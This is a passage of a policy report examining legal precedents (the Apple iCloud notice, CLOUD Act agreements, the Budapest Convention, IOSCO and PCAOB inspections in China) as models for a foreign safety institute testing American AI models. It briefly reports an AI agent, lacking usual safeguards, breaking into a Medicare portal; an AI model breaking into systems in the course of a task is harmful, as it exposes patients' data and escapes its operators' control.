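In January 2025, the British government ordered Apple to create a way for British authorities to read data that customers store in iCloud under Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts backups and other files with keys that only the user holds, so Apple cannot hand over readable data even under a lawful order. The British order reportedly covered users anywhere in the world.

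Britain used a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers. Apple was not allowed to tell Congress or American regulators about the notice. The public learned of it from the Washington Post in February 2025, and Apple soon withdrew the feature in Britain.

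In its November 2024 report, the Justice Department told Congress that it had no major disputes with Britain over access to data. Officials knew at the time that Britain was preparing a demand on Apple, according to people familiar with the process quoted in a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The department had reminded Britain that the agreement could not require providers to be able to decrypt data. It also maintained that any demand for weaker security would come under British surveillance law, outside the scope of the CLOUD Act.

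Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren said this reasoning "splits the finest of hairs" and asked the department to reconsider. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review and wrote that a back door into Americans' encrypted data would be a clear and egregious violation of their privacy.

The department's position is a defensible reading of the text. The agreement governed how Britain could obtain data from Apple, for which crimes and about whom, but not how Apple built iCloud. The rule on decryption means that the agreement itself creates no duty to decrypt, but the rule does not clearly stop Britain from creating one under its own law.

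Salgado told Congress that if Apple had complied with the British order, British authorities could have obtained the backups in readable form through the CLOUD Act agreement, and so could any other government with its own agreement. The ban on targeting Americans would have given them limited protection, because British agencies can still collect their messages incidentally and hackers and spies could exploit the same weakness. Two sources told the Washington Post that the FBI, which had failed to get such access at home, would have had a stronger legal case for it once Apple had built the mechanism for Britain.

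Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears certain national security cases. Privacy International, a campaign group with its own case before the tribunal, tracks the dispute on its page *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. In April 2025, the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep all information about Apple's case secret. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed.

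Apple filed a new claim in 2026 against a narrower demand, which Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes as Britain's response to losing the fight the year before. On 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that they rejected the government's argument that even admitting this would damage national security. A government spokesperson replied that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

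The judges have not yet decided whether the notice, whose text remains secret, is lawful. A hearing on that is likely in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a community news report that cites Apple's support page.

Published accounts describe American political pressure and litigation in Britain, and none credits the agreement's procedure for objections. That procedure covers orders for data, so it would have been little use against an order to change a product. President Trump likened the British demand to "something that you hear about with China". Rubio's diplomats now have to rebut the same comparison when foreigners apply it to the CLOUD Act.

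Salgado wants to close the gap by amending the Act. The Attorney General would have to consider whether a partner country forces companies to weaken security or give advance notice of product changes. American companies would also be free to tell the Justice Department about such demands. Salgado would keep the agreements because he thinks the threat of losing one gives the United States influence over its partners. The Apple case offers some support, since Britain narrowed its demand, but it is hard to separate the effect of that threat from the effect of anything else Washington could have threatened.

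### Could an agreement like this let AISI test a model?

The existing agreements would not give foreign safety institutes access to frontier models, because they cover the communications of a provider's customers and records about those customers. A British detective could probably use one to get a fraud suspect's conversations with a chatbot, if the suspect was outside the United States and was not an American. The agreement would not cover the chatbot's weights, which belong to the company and are neither customer communications nor customer records.

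The limit on targeting is also a problem, because the Act counts a company incorporated in the United States as an American person. An order for OpenAI's own files would therefore intentionally target an American. The Australian police would probably face the same obstacle if they wanted the logs of the Medicare breach, because the records concern the company's own conduct and there was no outside customer whose account they could name, so they would have to use the MLAT.

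The American blocking law does not forbid a developer to show AISI its own model. The legal obstacle is more likely to be an export control, like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. One possible solution, which resembles a CLOUD Act agreement, is a standing export authorization for a trusted institute. The American government would approve AISI in advance, for named kinds of tests and a fixed number of years. A developer could then give AISI access without applying for permission each time or fearing prosecution. The comparison with the CLOUD Act is an inference, since the Act was not written for model testing, and the authorization would need its own legal basis.

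A similar agreement for AI testing would have helped with only one of the two problems that AISI had in 2026. When the White House wanted its own review to come before British tests, a standing authorization could have committed it to let the tests proceed. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the published facts don't suggest that permission was the issue. A CLOUD Act agreement works because British authorities can issue an order under British law for the company to answer. AISI has no power to issue one, so an agreement on the same model would leave every developer free to refuse. Australia's planned regulator would be in a better position, because it could combine American permission with an Australian duty to allow testing.

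The British wiretaps help with a problem that the MLAT could not resolve, which is that a test result does not exist when the institute asks for it. An interception order also covers future material, which the agency collects over a set period through a connection the provider has to keep open. That is a closer precedent for three weeks of access to a running model, but still an imperfect one, because an agency that intercepts messages records what other people write, while AISI would make the model do things it would not otherwise have done, some of them dangerous.

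The conditions for approval would have to change too. The Attorney General examines whether a partner respects rights and the rule of law, but for AISI the United States would care more about whether the institute can protect its login details, contain an agent during a cyber test and keep a report on a broken safeguard away from attackers. A country could meet every condition in the CLOUD Act and still have an institute with poor computer security. Five years between reviews would also be too long, given that AISI had to pause and redesign its riskiest cyber tests within a few months of July 2026.

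The CSIS paper suggests narrower agreements for countries that differ more from the United States, with adjustable limits on the crimes, the agencies, the type of surveillance and its duration. Most of these limits have an equivalent in testing. An agreement could cover only cyber and biological risks, name AISI as the only British body that may request access, and cap each test at a few weeks. It could allow black-box access from the start and require separate approval for anything deeper. The permission clauses would also work well for testing. The United States might let AISI use its findings to advise the British government but require consent before AISI gives them to an intelligence agency, just as Britain allows its data to be used in most American trials but requires its permission in death penalty cases.

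American officials would probably not accept a system in which the institute deals with a company without the Justice Department's knowledge, since in 2026 they insisted on seeing new models first. Salgado's proposal to send the government a copy and give it a short period to object looks like a reasonable compromise. A ten-day wait is a substantial loss if the model is due out in a month, but the institute and the company could prepare the test in the meantime.

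Any such agreement would also have to deal with a partner that uses its domestic law to demand what the agreement does not provide, as the Apple dispute showed. Suppose Britain had permission to test American models through a supervised connection and then passed a law requiring developers to keep a copy of the weights in London. If the agreement covered only AISI's requests, the United States would have to argue about its scope, as it did over iCloud. A better agreement would forbid either side from using other powers to get deeper access than it allows, and would guarantee that a company may always tell its own government about a demand.

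AISI often wants a model with its filters off. Providing one is less dangerous than complying with the Apple order would have been, because the company can run that version separately and leave the public product unchanged. An interface that lets British testers examine a model's activations is a more lasting concern. Once a developer has built one, it can no longer tell other governments that such access is impossible, and some of them may be less trustworthy than Britain.

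American lawmakers may be suspicious of the idea after the Apple dispute. In his testimony, Salgado also attacked recent British legislation that can force companies to give the Home Office advance notice of changes to their products, which he said amounted to a veto over American innovation. Although that power serves surveillance and has nothing to do with AISI, members of Congress could see a British request to examine every new American model before release as similar, particularly if Britain backed it with a statute.

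The lopsided use of the data agreement shows that the United States will sometimes grant a partner far more access than it expects to use itself. It did so partly because it hoped to reduce the Justice Department's workload and see fewer hostile laws abroad. A testing agreement would be at least as lopsided, because none of the leading developers is British. Britain would need to offer something else in return, and AISI's test results are probably the most useful thing it has.

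## The Budapest Convention and its Second Protocol

MLATs and CLOUD Act agreements usually bind two countries, but the Convention on Cybercrime binds dozens. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, and 13 more countries have been invited to join, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States, Britain and Australia are all parties.

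The parties must make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into a computer, and give their police certain powers over electronic data. They must also help each other obtain electronic evidence of any crime, so the London detective's fraud case would qualify. Her request would still go through the British MLAT, because the convention's procedure for ordinary requests is a fallback for countries without a treaty between them. That procedure has similar rules on refusal and confidentiality, but it limits how evidence can be used only if the state providing the evidence sets a condition.

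The convention's fallback procedure is no faster than a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). Seger, then executive secretary of the committee that represents the convention's parties, wrote in *India and the Budapest Convention* (2016) that response times of six to 24 months appeared to be the norm for mutual legal assistance, and that investigators gave up on many requests. The convention's more useful tools for model testing are those that can be used before a full request for assistance is made, or without one.

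### Preserving a model and its logs

A company may delete its logs long before an MLAT request succeeds. Article 29 therefore lets one state ask another to have specific data preserved. The company keeps the data but does not yet share it abroad. The request must identify the offence and the data, explain why preservation is necessary, and state that a full request will follow. The data must be kept for at least 60 days. Once the full request arrives, preservation continues until the other state decides on it.

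A state can refuse a preservation request only on a few grounds, mainly that the offence is political or that preservation would harm its essential interests. It cannot demand dual criminality for the computer crimes the convention defines, but it may reserve the right to do so for other offences.

On the day they learned of the Medicare breach, Australian police could have used Article 29 to ask the United States to have OpenAI preserve the agent's logs and instructions. Those records were nearly 12 weeks old by then, and preservation could not have recovered anything the company had already deleted.

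A safety institute could not make such a request, since it has no offence to name. But preservation is probably the easiest of the convention's tools to adapt. A testing agreement could require a developer to keep an exact copy of any model version that causes an incident or that an institute has asked to test. The copy would need to include the model's filters, instructions and tools as well as its weights, because they all affect its behaviour. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a test of the public version might not reproduce what it did.

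Nothing would cross a border at this stage, so the United States could agree to preservation before deciding whether AISI may examine the copy. Preservation would also make late permission more useful. If approval took ten months, AISI could still find out what the public had been using, although too late to influence the release.

### Contact points for incidents

Article 35 requires each party to have a contact point that is available day and night, with trained and equipped staff. The contact point gives technical advice and legal information, and arranges or carries out work to preserve data, collect evidence and find suspects.

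AI incidents call for a similar register of contacts at institutes, developers and cyber security agencies. It would have given OpenAI a better place to report the Medicare breach than an address for public tip-offs. But it would not have shortened the longer delay, which was the 29 days the company took to write. An agreement would therefore also need a reporting deadline.

The network would also have helped AISI during its July 2026 cyber test, because a contact point abroad could have quickly warned the maintainers of a project targeted by an agent.

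Article 26 lets a state share information from its own investigations without waiting for a request. The state can first ask for confidentiality or other conditions, and a recipient that accepts the information on those terms must follow them. An equivalent rule would let CAISI warn AISI about a dangerous model flaw that AISI had never thought to test for.

### Access with the owner's consent

Article 32(b) has caused more argument than the rest of the convention. It allows a state to obtain data stored in another party's territory "without the authorisation of another Party" if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data gives lawful and voluntary consent.

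After discussing at length when a state might act alone in this way, the drafters decided that they couldn't yet write complete rules. They included only the situations on which everyone agreed, and neither authorised nor ruled out others. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3* (2014), adopted by the parties' committee, gives an example in which police arrest a suspected drug trafficker with a mailbox open on a phone. They may read the mailbox if the suspect agrees and they are sure that it is on a server in another party's territory.

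According to the guidance, nobody may force or deceive a person into consenting, and accepting a website's terms and conditions might not count as consent. A company can consent to the disclosure of its own data but usually not its customers' data, because it only holds that data and does not own or control it. The police may notify the other state but do not have to, and they must follow the same legal standards as they would at home.

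India has stayed out of the convention, partly because it believes Article 32(b) infringes sovereignty. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, India also objects that other countries drafted the treaty without it and that the treaty's promise of mutual assistance is too weak. Seger replied that the 2014 guidance had confirmed how little Article 32(b) covers, and that some Indian officials then complained that the article was too limited. He also pointed out that India had joined a Council of Europe tax treaty that it had not helped negotiate.

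Seger's reply is only partly reassuring. Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, notes that the guidance is not binding and that parties cannot make reservations to Article 32. A new member therefore has to accept the whole article and trust the others to keep to the narrow reading.

Russia has been more hostile. At the UN in July 2024, the Russian Delegation (2024) called the provision "infamous". It feared that an article in the draft UN treaty might also let one state access data on another's territory without going through the authorities there. In an October 2025 article for Just Security, an American website on law and security, Seger answered that ministers of the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, had agreed on the provision in Moscow in 1999. Russia also helped prepare the convention and began campaigning against it only in 2004.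 Seger thinks Russia's real reasons were that it wanted to control information and was not interested in fighting cybercrime.

The history is a good reason to doubt Russia's sincerity, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong. According to the article, others have refuted the Russian claims, but it doesn't go through the arguments. In their own guidance, the parties concede part of the point, warning that many of them would object if foreign police directly approached a person on their territory, and that some would treat this as a crime.

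### Could a developer simply consent?

A developer is in a better position to consent than an email provider because it owns the weights and most of its internal records, though transcripts of customers' conversations would be an exception. A clause modelled on Article 32(b) could therefore let AISI run a test with the developer's consent, without approval from either government.

Such a clause would have three limits. First, Article 32(b) covers stored data in criminal investigations, so the new clause would have to expressly cover running models and safety tests. Second, consent must be lawful. Under the June 2026 directive, Anthropic could not lawfully have agreed to let British testers use the two covered models, so a consent clause would have been useless unless the United States had also promised not to forbid the test. Third, consent must be voluntary, which would be hard to claim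 in Australia if its planned regulator can penalize a company for refusing.

The American government would probably resist the clause anyway. It accepted Article 32(b) for electronic evidence, but in 2026 it at first insisted on reviewing new models before AISI did. Its position on frontier models was then closer to India's than to the one it had accepted in Budapest. The clause would have to require notice to the developer's state, which Article 32(b) leaves optional.

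### What the Second Protocol adds

By 2016, the parties' committee was discussing how to get evidence from cloud providers faster. Those discussions led to the Second Additional Protocol, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2021. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol To The Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) contains the full text.

Article 7 lets an authority in one country send an order directly to a service provider in another, as under a CLOUD Act agreement, but only for subscriber information. Subscriber information includes a customer's name, address and payment records, but not the content of messages. If the provider refuses, or doesn't answer within 30 days or a longer period set in the order, the authority has to go through the provider's government.

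That government can choose to receive a copy of every order, and a summary of the facts, at the same time as the provider. It can then tell the provider not to comply, either to protect its own investigations or on grounds that would justify refusing a mutual assistance request, but it must explain why. A state may also opt out of Article 7. The notice procedure is close to what Salgado wants to add to the CLOUD Act agreements, and it could work for model testing. CAISI would get a copy of AISI's request and could stop the test, but the request would not wait in a queue in Washington. The protocol requires only that the government act "without undue delay", which is too vague when a model is due out in a month.

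Article 8 sets time limits for requests between governments. A state that receives a foreign order must make reasonable efforts to serve it on the provider within 45 days. The provider then has at most 20 days to produce subscriber information, or 45 days for traffic data, such as the origin, destination and time of a message. A request could thus take 65 or 90 days, plus time for paperwork and sending the data on. For a detective, that would be much better than ten months, but it would still be too slow for testing an AI model before release.

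Article 9 lets the contact points ask for any stored data, including content, without a mutual assistance request in an emergency, defined as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. The other state must decide "on a rapidly expedited basis". An AI agent attacking a hospital's computers would probably qualify, but a model that might help criminals after its release next month probably would not. The protocol has no category for serious dangers that are a few weeks away.

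### Joint teams

Article 12 of the Second Protocol allows authorities from two or more countries to set up a joint investigation team. They agree in advance on its purpose, members, duration and location, on how it will gather and use evidence, and on what officials from one country may do in another. When the team needs something done in the United States, its American members ask their own authorities to do it under American law, so the other countries don't have to send a formal request each time.

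Team members may use the shared evidence for the purpose they agreed on. To use it to pursue other crimes, they need consent from the side that provided it, except where fundamental legal principles require disclosure to protect an accused person. They may also use it to prevent an emergency, but must then notify the other side. Each team can replace these rules with its own. Because Britain and the United States already have an MLAT, the rules on teams would apply between them only if both chose to use them. Any parties to the protocol can still agree on a joint investigation case by case.

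This is the protocol's best model for a sensitive test. AISI and CAISI could form a team to test one model for a few weeks. CAISI staff would handle the weights or the internal controls in the United States, and AISI staff would design the experiments. CAISI would see AISI's questions, but the developer would not have to see them unless the method of access exposed them. The American government would know about every step because its own officials would carry out many of them. The two institutes have already tested models together without a treaty, so the benefit of a treaty would be to settle the terms before a dispute and make them harder to withdraw.

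Joint teams under Article 12 require mutual agreement, however, so the article would not have helped AISI while the White House was blocking British tests.

### Data protection and the right to suspend

Article 14 sets detailed rules for personal data. The recipient must keep the data secure, limit how long it holds them, and get permission before passing them to another country. If a leak creates a significant risk of harm to people or to the other state, the recipient must act promptly to reduce that risk, including by notifying the authority that sent the data. But it may delay or omit the notice if giving notice could endanger national security. If an AISI password were stolen, an American developer would want a much narrower exception to the notice requirement.

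A state can suspend transfers if it has substantial evidence of a systematic or material breach of these rules, or of a material breach about to happen. It must first give reasonable notice and try to resolve the matter by consultation. But it can suspend transfers immediately if a breach poses a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety, or of substantial harm to their reputation or finances. It must lift the suspension once the other state fixes the problem.

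The data protection rules cover only information about individuals, so they don't protect a company's trade secrets. Their suspension procedure would still be worth copying. It would let the United States cut off access quickly after a serious leak at AISI, but would require evidence and talks for a longer interruption. AISI would also know what it had to fix to regain access.

### Four of the five ratifications it needs

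The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and has yet to reach that number. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page listed 52 signatories and four ratifications on 19 November 2026. Hungary became the third country to ratify in February 2026, and Costa Rica the fourth in April. The United States signed the protocol on 12 May 2022, the day it opened for signature, and Britain signed that November.

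The protocol cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if another country had ratified on 20 November, the protocol could not have taken effect before March 2027, more than five years after its adoption.

### The UN convention signed in Hanoi

Russia wanted a UN treaty to replace the Budapest Convention. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 in 2019 to start work on one, despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

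Most of the UN treaty's main provisions come from the Budapest Convention, and both treaties also cover electronic evidence of crimes unrelated to hacking. The UN treaty covers such crimes only if they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, but it also requires states to treat offences under other UN treaties as crimes when people commit them by computer.

The larger difference is in who can join. A country that is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in negotiating the Budapest Convention can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties, after the Council examines its laws and safeguards. Any of the 193 UN members can join the UN treaty without such a check.

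Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the treaty would give abusive governments powerful new means to pursue critics abroad. The treaty does require states to respect human rights, and it may not be interpreted as permitting the suppression of free expression. Iran, with Russian support, forced seven rounds of votes on removing such safeguards, and each time only about twenty countries voted with it. Business groups told negotiators that governments might apply the safeguards unevenly. That seems likely, since a government that jails its critics will also decide whether its own requests respect their rights.

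The UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories on 4 December 2026, including Britain and Australia but not the United States, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Only three countries had ratified it, and it needs 40. Vietnam became the third in April, Việt Nam News reported. Qatar does not consider itself bound by three of the eleven articles that define crimes, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. Russia also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026).

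Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalize the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and a Russian one that covers extremism, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Governments will consider whether to negotiate a protocol at a meeting in January 2027.

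In exchange for wider membership, the UN text has no equivalent of Article 32(b) and omits the Second Protocol's new tools for disclosing evidence across borders. According to the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, Russia is also drafting a law to stop its providers from answering foreign requests sent to them directly.

An agreement on model testing open to every country would probably lose its strongest provisions in the same way. It would have some appeal because it could include China, whose advanced models Western institutes might want to examine. Contact points and preservation might survive negotiation, since neither gives a foreign government access to anything. Access to unreleased models would more plausibly start in a small group that vets new members.

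### What slow ratification means for a treaty on AI

Signing the Second Protocol committed governments to very little. Before ratifying it, they must make sure that their laws let foreign authorities send orders to companies on their territory, and that their own authorities can meet the deadlines and protect the data. An agreement between two safety institutes would need fewer legal changes and would not have to wait for three other countries to ratify. But even the CLOUD Act agreement between Britain and the United States took three years from signature to its first orders.

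Countries were also under less pressure to ratify because companies were already cooperating without a treaty. Seger reports that in 2015, parties other than the United States sent about 140,000 requests to six large American providers and received data in about 60 per cent of cases. India, which was outside the convention, sent about 20,000 and received data in 48 per cent. Voluntary access to AI models could have the same effect. While developers keep giving AISI access, neither government has much reason to spend time on a treaty, and by the time a developer refuses, it will be too late to negotiate one for that model.

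Changing a treaty can be even harder. An amendment to the Budapest Convention takes effect only after all parties, currently 82, have accepted it. The committee can issue guidance notes more easily, but the one on Article 32 was adopted two years after the decision to write such notes, and it could only interpret the existing text. A treaty that listed specific tests or levels of access could be out of date before it took effect.

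Governments that want access to models within the next year or two would therefore have to begin with an agreement that needs no ratification, such as a memorandum between the institutes. They could negotiate a treaty in the meantime, and put the technical details in an annex that the institutes can change themselves. But a government can usually abandon a memorandum as easily as it signed it, so one would have given AISI little protection against the White House in 2026.

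## Agreements between financial supervisors

Securities regulators have cooperated for more than twenty years under the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, and a government can easily abandon it. IOSCO has members in more than 130 jurisdictions, and they regulate over 95 per cent of the world's securities markets, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

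Financial supervisors, unlike authorities using criminal evidence treaties, do not need to suspect an offence. They inspect firms routinely, much as AISI tests models. To inspect a firm abroad, they need the other country's cooperation. The United States and China disagreed over such inspections for more than a decade because American inspectors wanted to read audit files that China considered sensitive.

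### The securities regulators' memorandum

Suppose a British regulator suspects insider dealing through an American broker. It writes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with the facts, the records it wants and why, and the laws someone may have broken. The SEC can share its own files and obtain bank and brokerage records showing who controlled the account, what they traded, when and at what price. It can also question witnesses. If American law permits, a British official may attend and supply questions.

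The SEC can't refuse a request on the ground that the conduct would be legal in the United States. It can refuse if helping would break American law, if the request doesn't follow the memorandum, if American prosecutors have already brought a case against the same people on the same facts, or "on grounds of public interest or essential national interest". It must give reasons and consult the other side. Like the British MLAT, the memorandum gives people no right to challenge a request for their records.

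The British regulator may use the material for the purpose it stated and for related enforcement, including criminal prosecution. It needs American consent for any other use. It must keep the material confidential. If it receives a legally enforceable demand for the material, it must warn the SEC before complying and claim any available exemption. It may share material with a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that polices its members), but only after ensuring that the organisation will keep it confidential and not use it for competitive advantage. A testing agreement could usefully apply that last condition to any private firm that helped AISI with an evaluation.

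To join, a regulator fills in a questionnaire about its powers and attaches the relevant laws. A team from other regulators checks whether those laws let it obtain the records, compel statements and share both with foreign regulators. Three senior IOSCO chairs then decide, and a rejected applicant can ask IOSCO's board to review the decision. The check covers only legal powers, so it would not reveal whether an applicant's computers were secure. AISI would fail the check because it cannot compel a company to produce anything.

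IOSCO's agreement has no legal force, so IOSCO uses membership to enforce it. By 2013, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed, according to Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*, and IOSCO began barring the others from nominating candidates for its leadership. Full membership now requires a signature. A signatory that stops cooperating can face a deadline, a peer review, public notice of its failure, suspension and finally expulsion.

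Regulators exchanged information under the memorandum 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. They would be unlikely to keep asking if they rarely got answers, though the counts don't show whether the answers were good. The arrangement probably works without legal force because each regulator expects to need the others' help. That incentive would be weaker in a lopsided testing agreement, such as one between Britain and the United States.

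Amending the memorandum takes a unanimous recommendation from its signatories. According to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator (SFC), IOSCO instead approved a second, enhanced memorandum in 2017, which adds audit working papers, telephone and internet records, and the power to compel attendance at interviews. Members can sign it when they are ready, and 30 had done so by May 2025. Safety institutes could copy this arrangement with a basic agreement that covers black-box testing and a second that gives deeper access to institutes with better security.

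A request under the IOSCO texts still has to identify laws that someone may have broken, which makes the texts less similar to model testing. According to a separate agreement among Asia-Pacific regulators, published by the Financial Regulatory Commission of Mongolia (2023), both memoranda primarily cover enforcement. That agreement provides for cooperation in supervision. The inspection of audit firms is a closer comparison with model testing.

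### American inspectors and Chinese secrecy law

An auditor checks a company's accounts and records the checks in working papers. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. It inspects these firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and for years China was the main jurisdiction that refused inspections.

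Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission restricted American access to audit documents on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes two attempts at a compromise, a memorandum in 2013 and a pilot inspection programme that began in 2016. The pilot ended in an impasse because the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) judged the access insufficient. Among its complaints was that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before American inspectors could see them (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations*).

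In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The law required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government's position kept it from fully inspecting audit firms. After three consecutive years of such findings, the SEC would have to ban trading in shares of the companies those firms audited. The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The finding covered 15 audit firms, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

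On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol. They have not published it, reportedly at China's request. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three conditions for complete access: the PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine; its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed; and its staff could interview anyone involved in an audit.

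The Chinese summary had a different emphasis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CSRC spoke of "thorough communications" to plan inspections and said that Chinese authorities would obtain and transfer all the material. China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement* reports that the CSRC also described the arrangement as reciprocal, with each side able to inspect in the other's jurisdiction. The vagueness may have made the deal easier for both governments to defend, but it meant that only an inspection could settle what they had agreed.

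### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. The inspection team was more than double the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, gives an unusually detailed account of how the inspection worked.

American staff chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told the firms and the Chinese authorities of the choice only after both sides had signed the protocol. They examined eight audits, deliberately including types that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The Congressional Research Service had noted in September that the first batch contained no state-owned companies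 managed by the central government, so the inspections may have missed the most sensitive files.

American and Chinese regulators described the interviews differently. The law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) quotes the CSRC as saying that Chinese authorities "will take part in and assist in interviews and testimonies". The SEC said that investigators could question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts. Both accounts could be true, but an auditor may speak less freely with an official of their own government in the room. The PCAOB reported that the Chinese side arranged every interview the PCAOB requested.

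Inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages. The protocol made restricted data, including personal information, "view only", meaning inspectors could read it but not take it away. The PCAOB could obtain other documents through the Chinese authorities. To test this, it requested one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and both arrived on time. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection US listed Chinese firms audit records*. The PCAOB could also pass information to the SEC.

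On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB found that it had complete access and withdrew its findings of the previous year. Its chair, Erica Williams, warned in a PCAOB (2022) statement that this was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms. Inspectors had found numerous potential deficiencies, about as many as in first inspections elsewhere. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding about access, because the PCAOB was judging an agreement it had signed itself, and the text remains secret. But the inspections were clearly more than a formality, since they turned up so many potential deficiencies.

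### Access since 2022

The PCAOB has since inspected the firms that audit 99 per cent of US-listed Chinese companies by market value, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on potential delisting of Chinese companies*. The PCAOB found a high rate of deficiencies but did not consider it abnormal for a country new to inspection.

The threat of a trading ban remains. Congress shortened the period from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB must reconsider its position at least once a year. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out that one blocked audit could in principle lead to a finding against the whole jurisdiction if the obstruction came from a policy applying to all auditors there. At the end of 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect.

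In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first such visit by a head of the organisation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing, while officials in Washington were examining the agreement more closely. The inspections have evidently moved beyond Hong Kong, where China insisted they be held in 2022. Access has lasted four years, which is a good record given how little the two governments trust each other.

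### Inspecting a model like an audit

No source applies the protocol to AI, so this comparison is an inference. The protocol's most useful feature for AISI is that inspectors choose what to inspect. The PCAOB selects audits by risk and complexity and needs no evidence of wrongdoing. AISI could likewise choose models that were much more capable than their predecessors or had unusual access to the internet. The United States could still set security conditions for the test, but it could not steer AISI towards a harmless model.

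AISI could also copy the way the PCAOB tried out the agreement. If Britain and the United States signed one, the first test should involve the kind of model that Washington had previously blocked, because a successful test of an old public model would prove very little.

View-only review would suit a developer's internal records. AISI staff could read transcripts about dangerous pathogens in a secure room at the company, then leave with their conclusions but no copies. They would remember some of what they read, so this protects a long technical document better than a simple trade secret. Interviews would also be useful, because an engineer who had trained the model could tell AISI where to look for a hidden weakness, which might save days of guessing.

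Copying the Chinese role in transferring documents would need more care. If CAISI checked everything that AISI took out of the room, it could catch leaks but also delay unwelcome results. One remedy, modeled on the PCAOB's two delivery dates, is to set a deadline for each transfer and treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

Audit papers are much less dangerous than a frontier model, however. A thief could use them to embarrass a company or trade on its secrets, and a government may have good reasons to protect them, but a thief with a model's weights might run the model to attack a hospital's network. Reading without copying also gives weaker protection when testers inspect a running model, because they have to record its answers, which could then be used to train another model to imitate it (distillation). The protocol's rules on viewing and removal would therefore need to be supplemented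 with technical limits on what testers could do with the model.

Delay also matters less when inspecting audits than when evaluating a model before its release. The PCAOB examines completed audits, so three extra weeks in Hong Kong make little difference.

### A price for refusing

Williams said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in praising Congress, but the chronology supports her claim. The 2013 memorandum and 2016 pilot did not produce full access, and China signed the protocol less than two years after the 2020 law. The Chinese regulator began helping with American document requests in April 2022, four months before the signing. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the law probably prompted the agreement.

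The threat was effective partly because the SEC had to carry it out once the period ran out. It was also large, because Chinese companies wanted to raise money in American stock markets, which were worth $52.2 trillion in 2022, 2.6 times as much as those of mainland China and Hong Kong combined.

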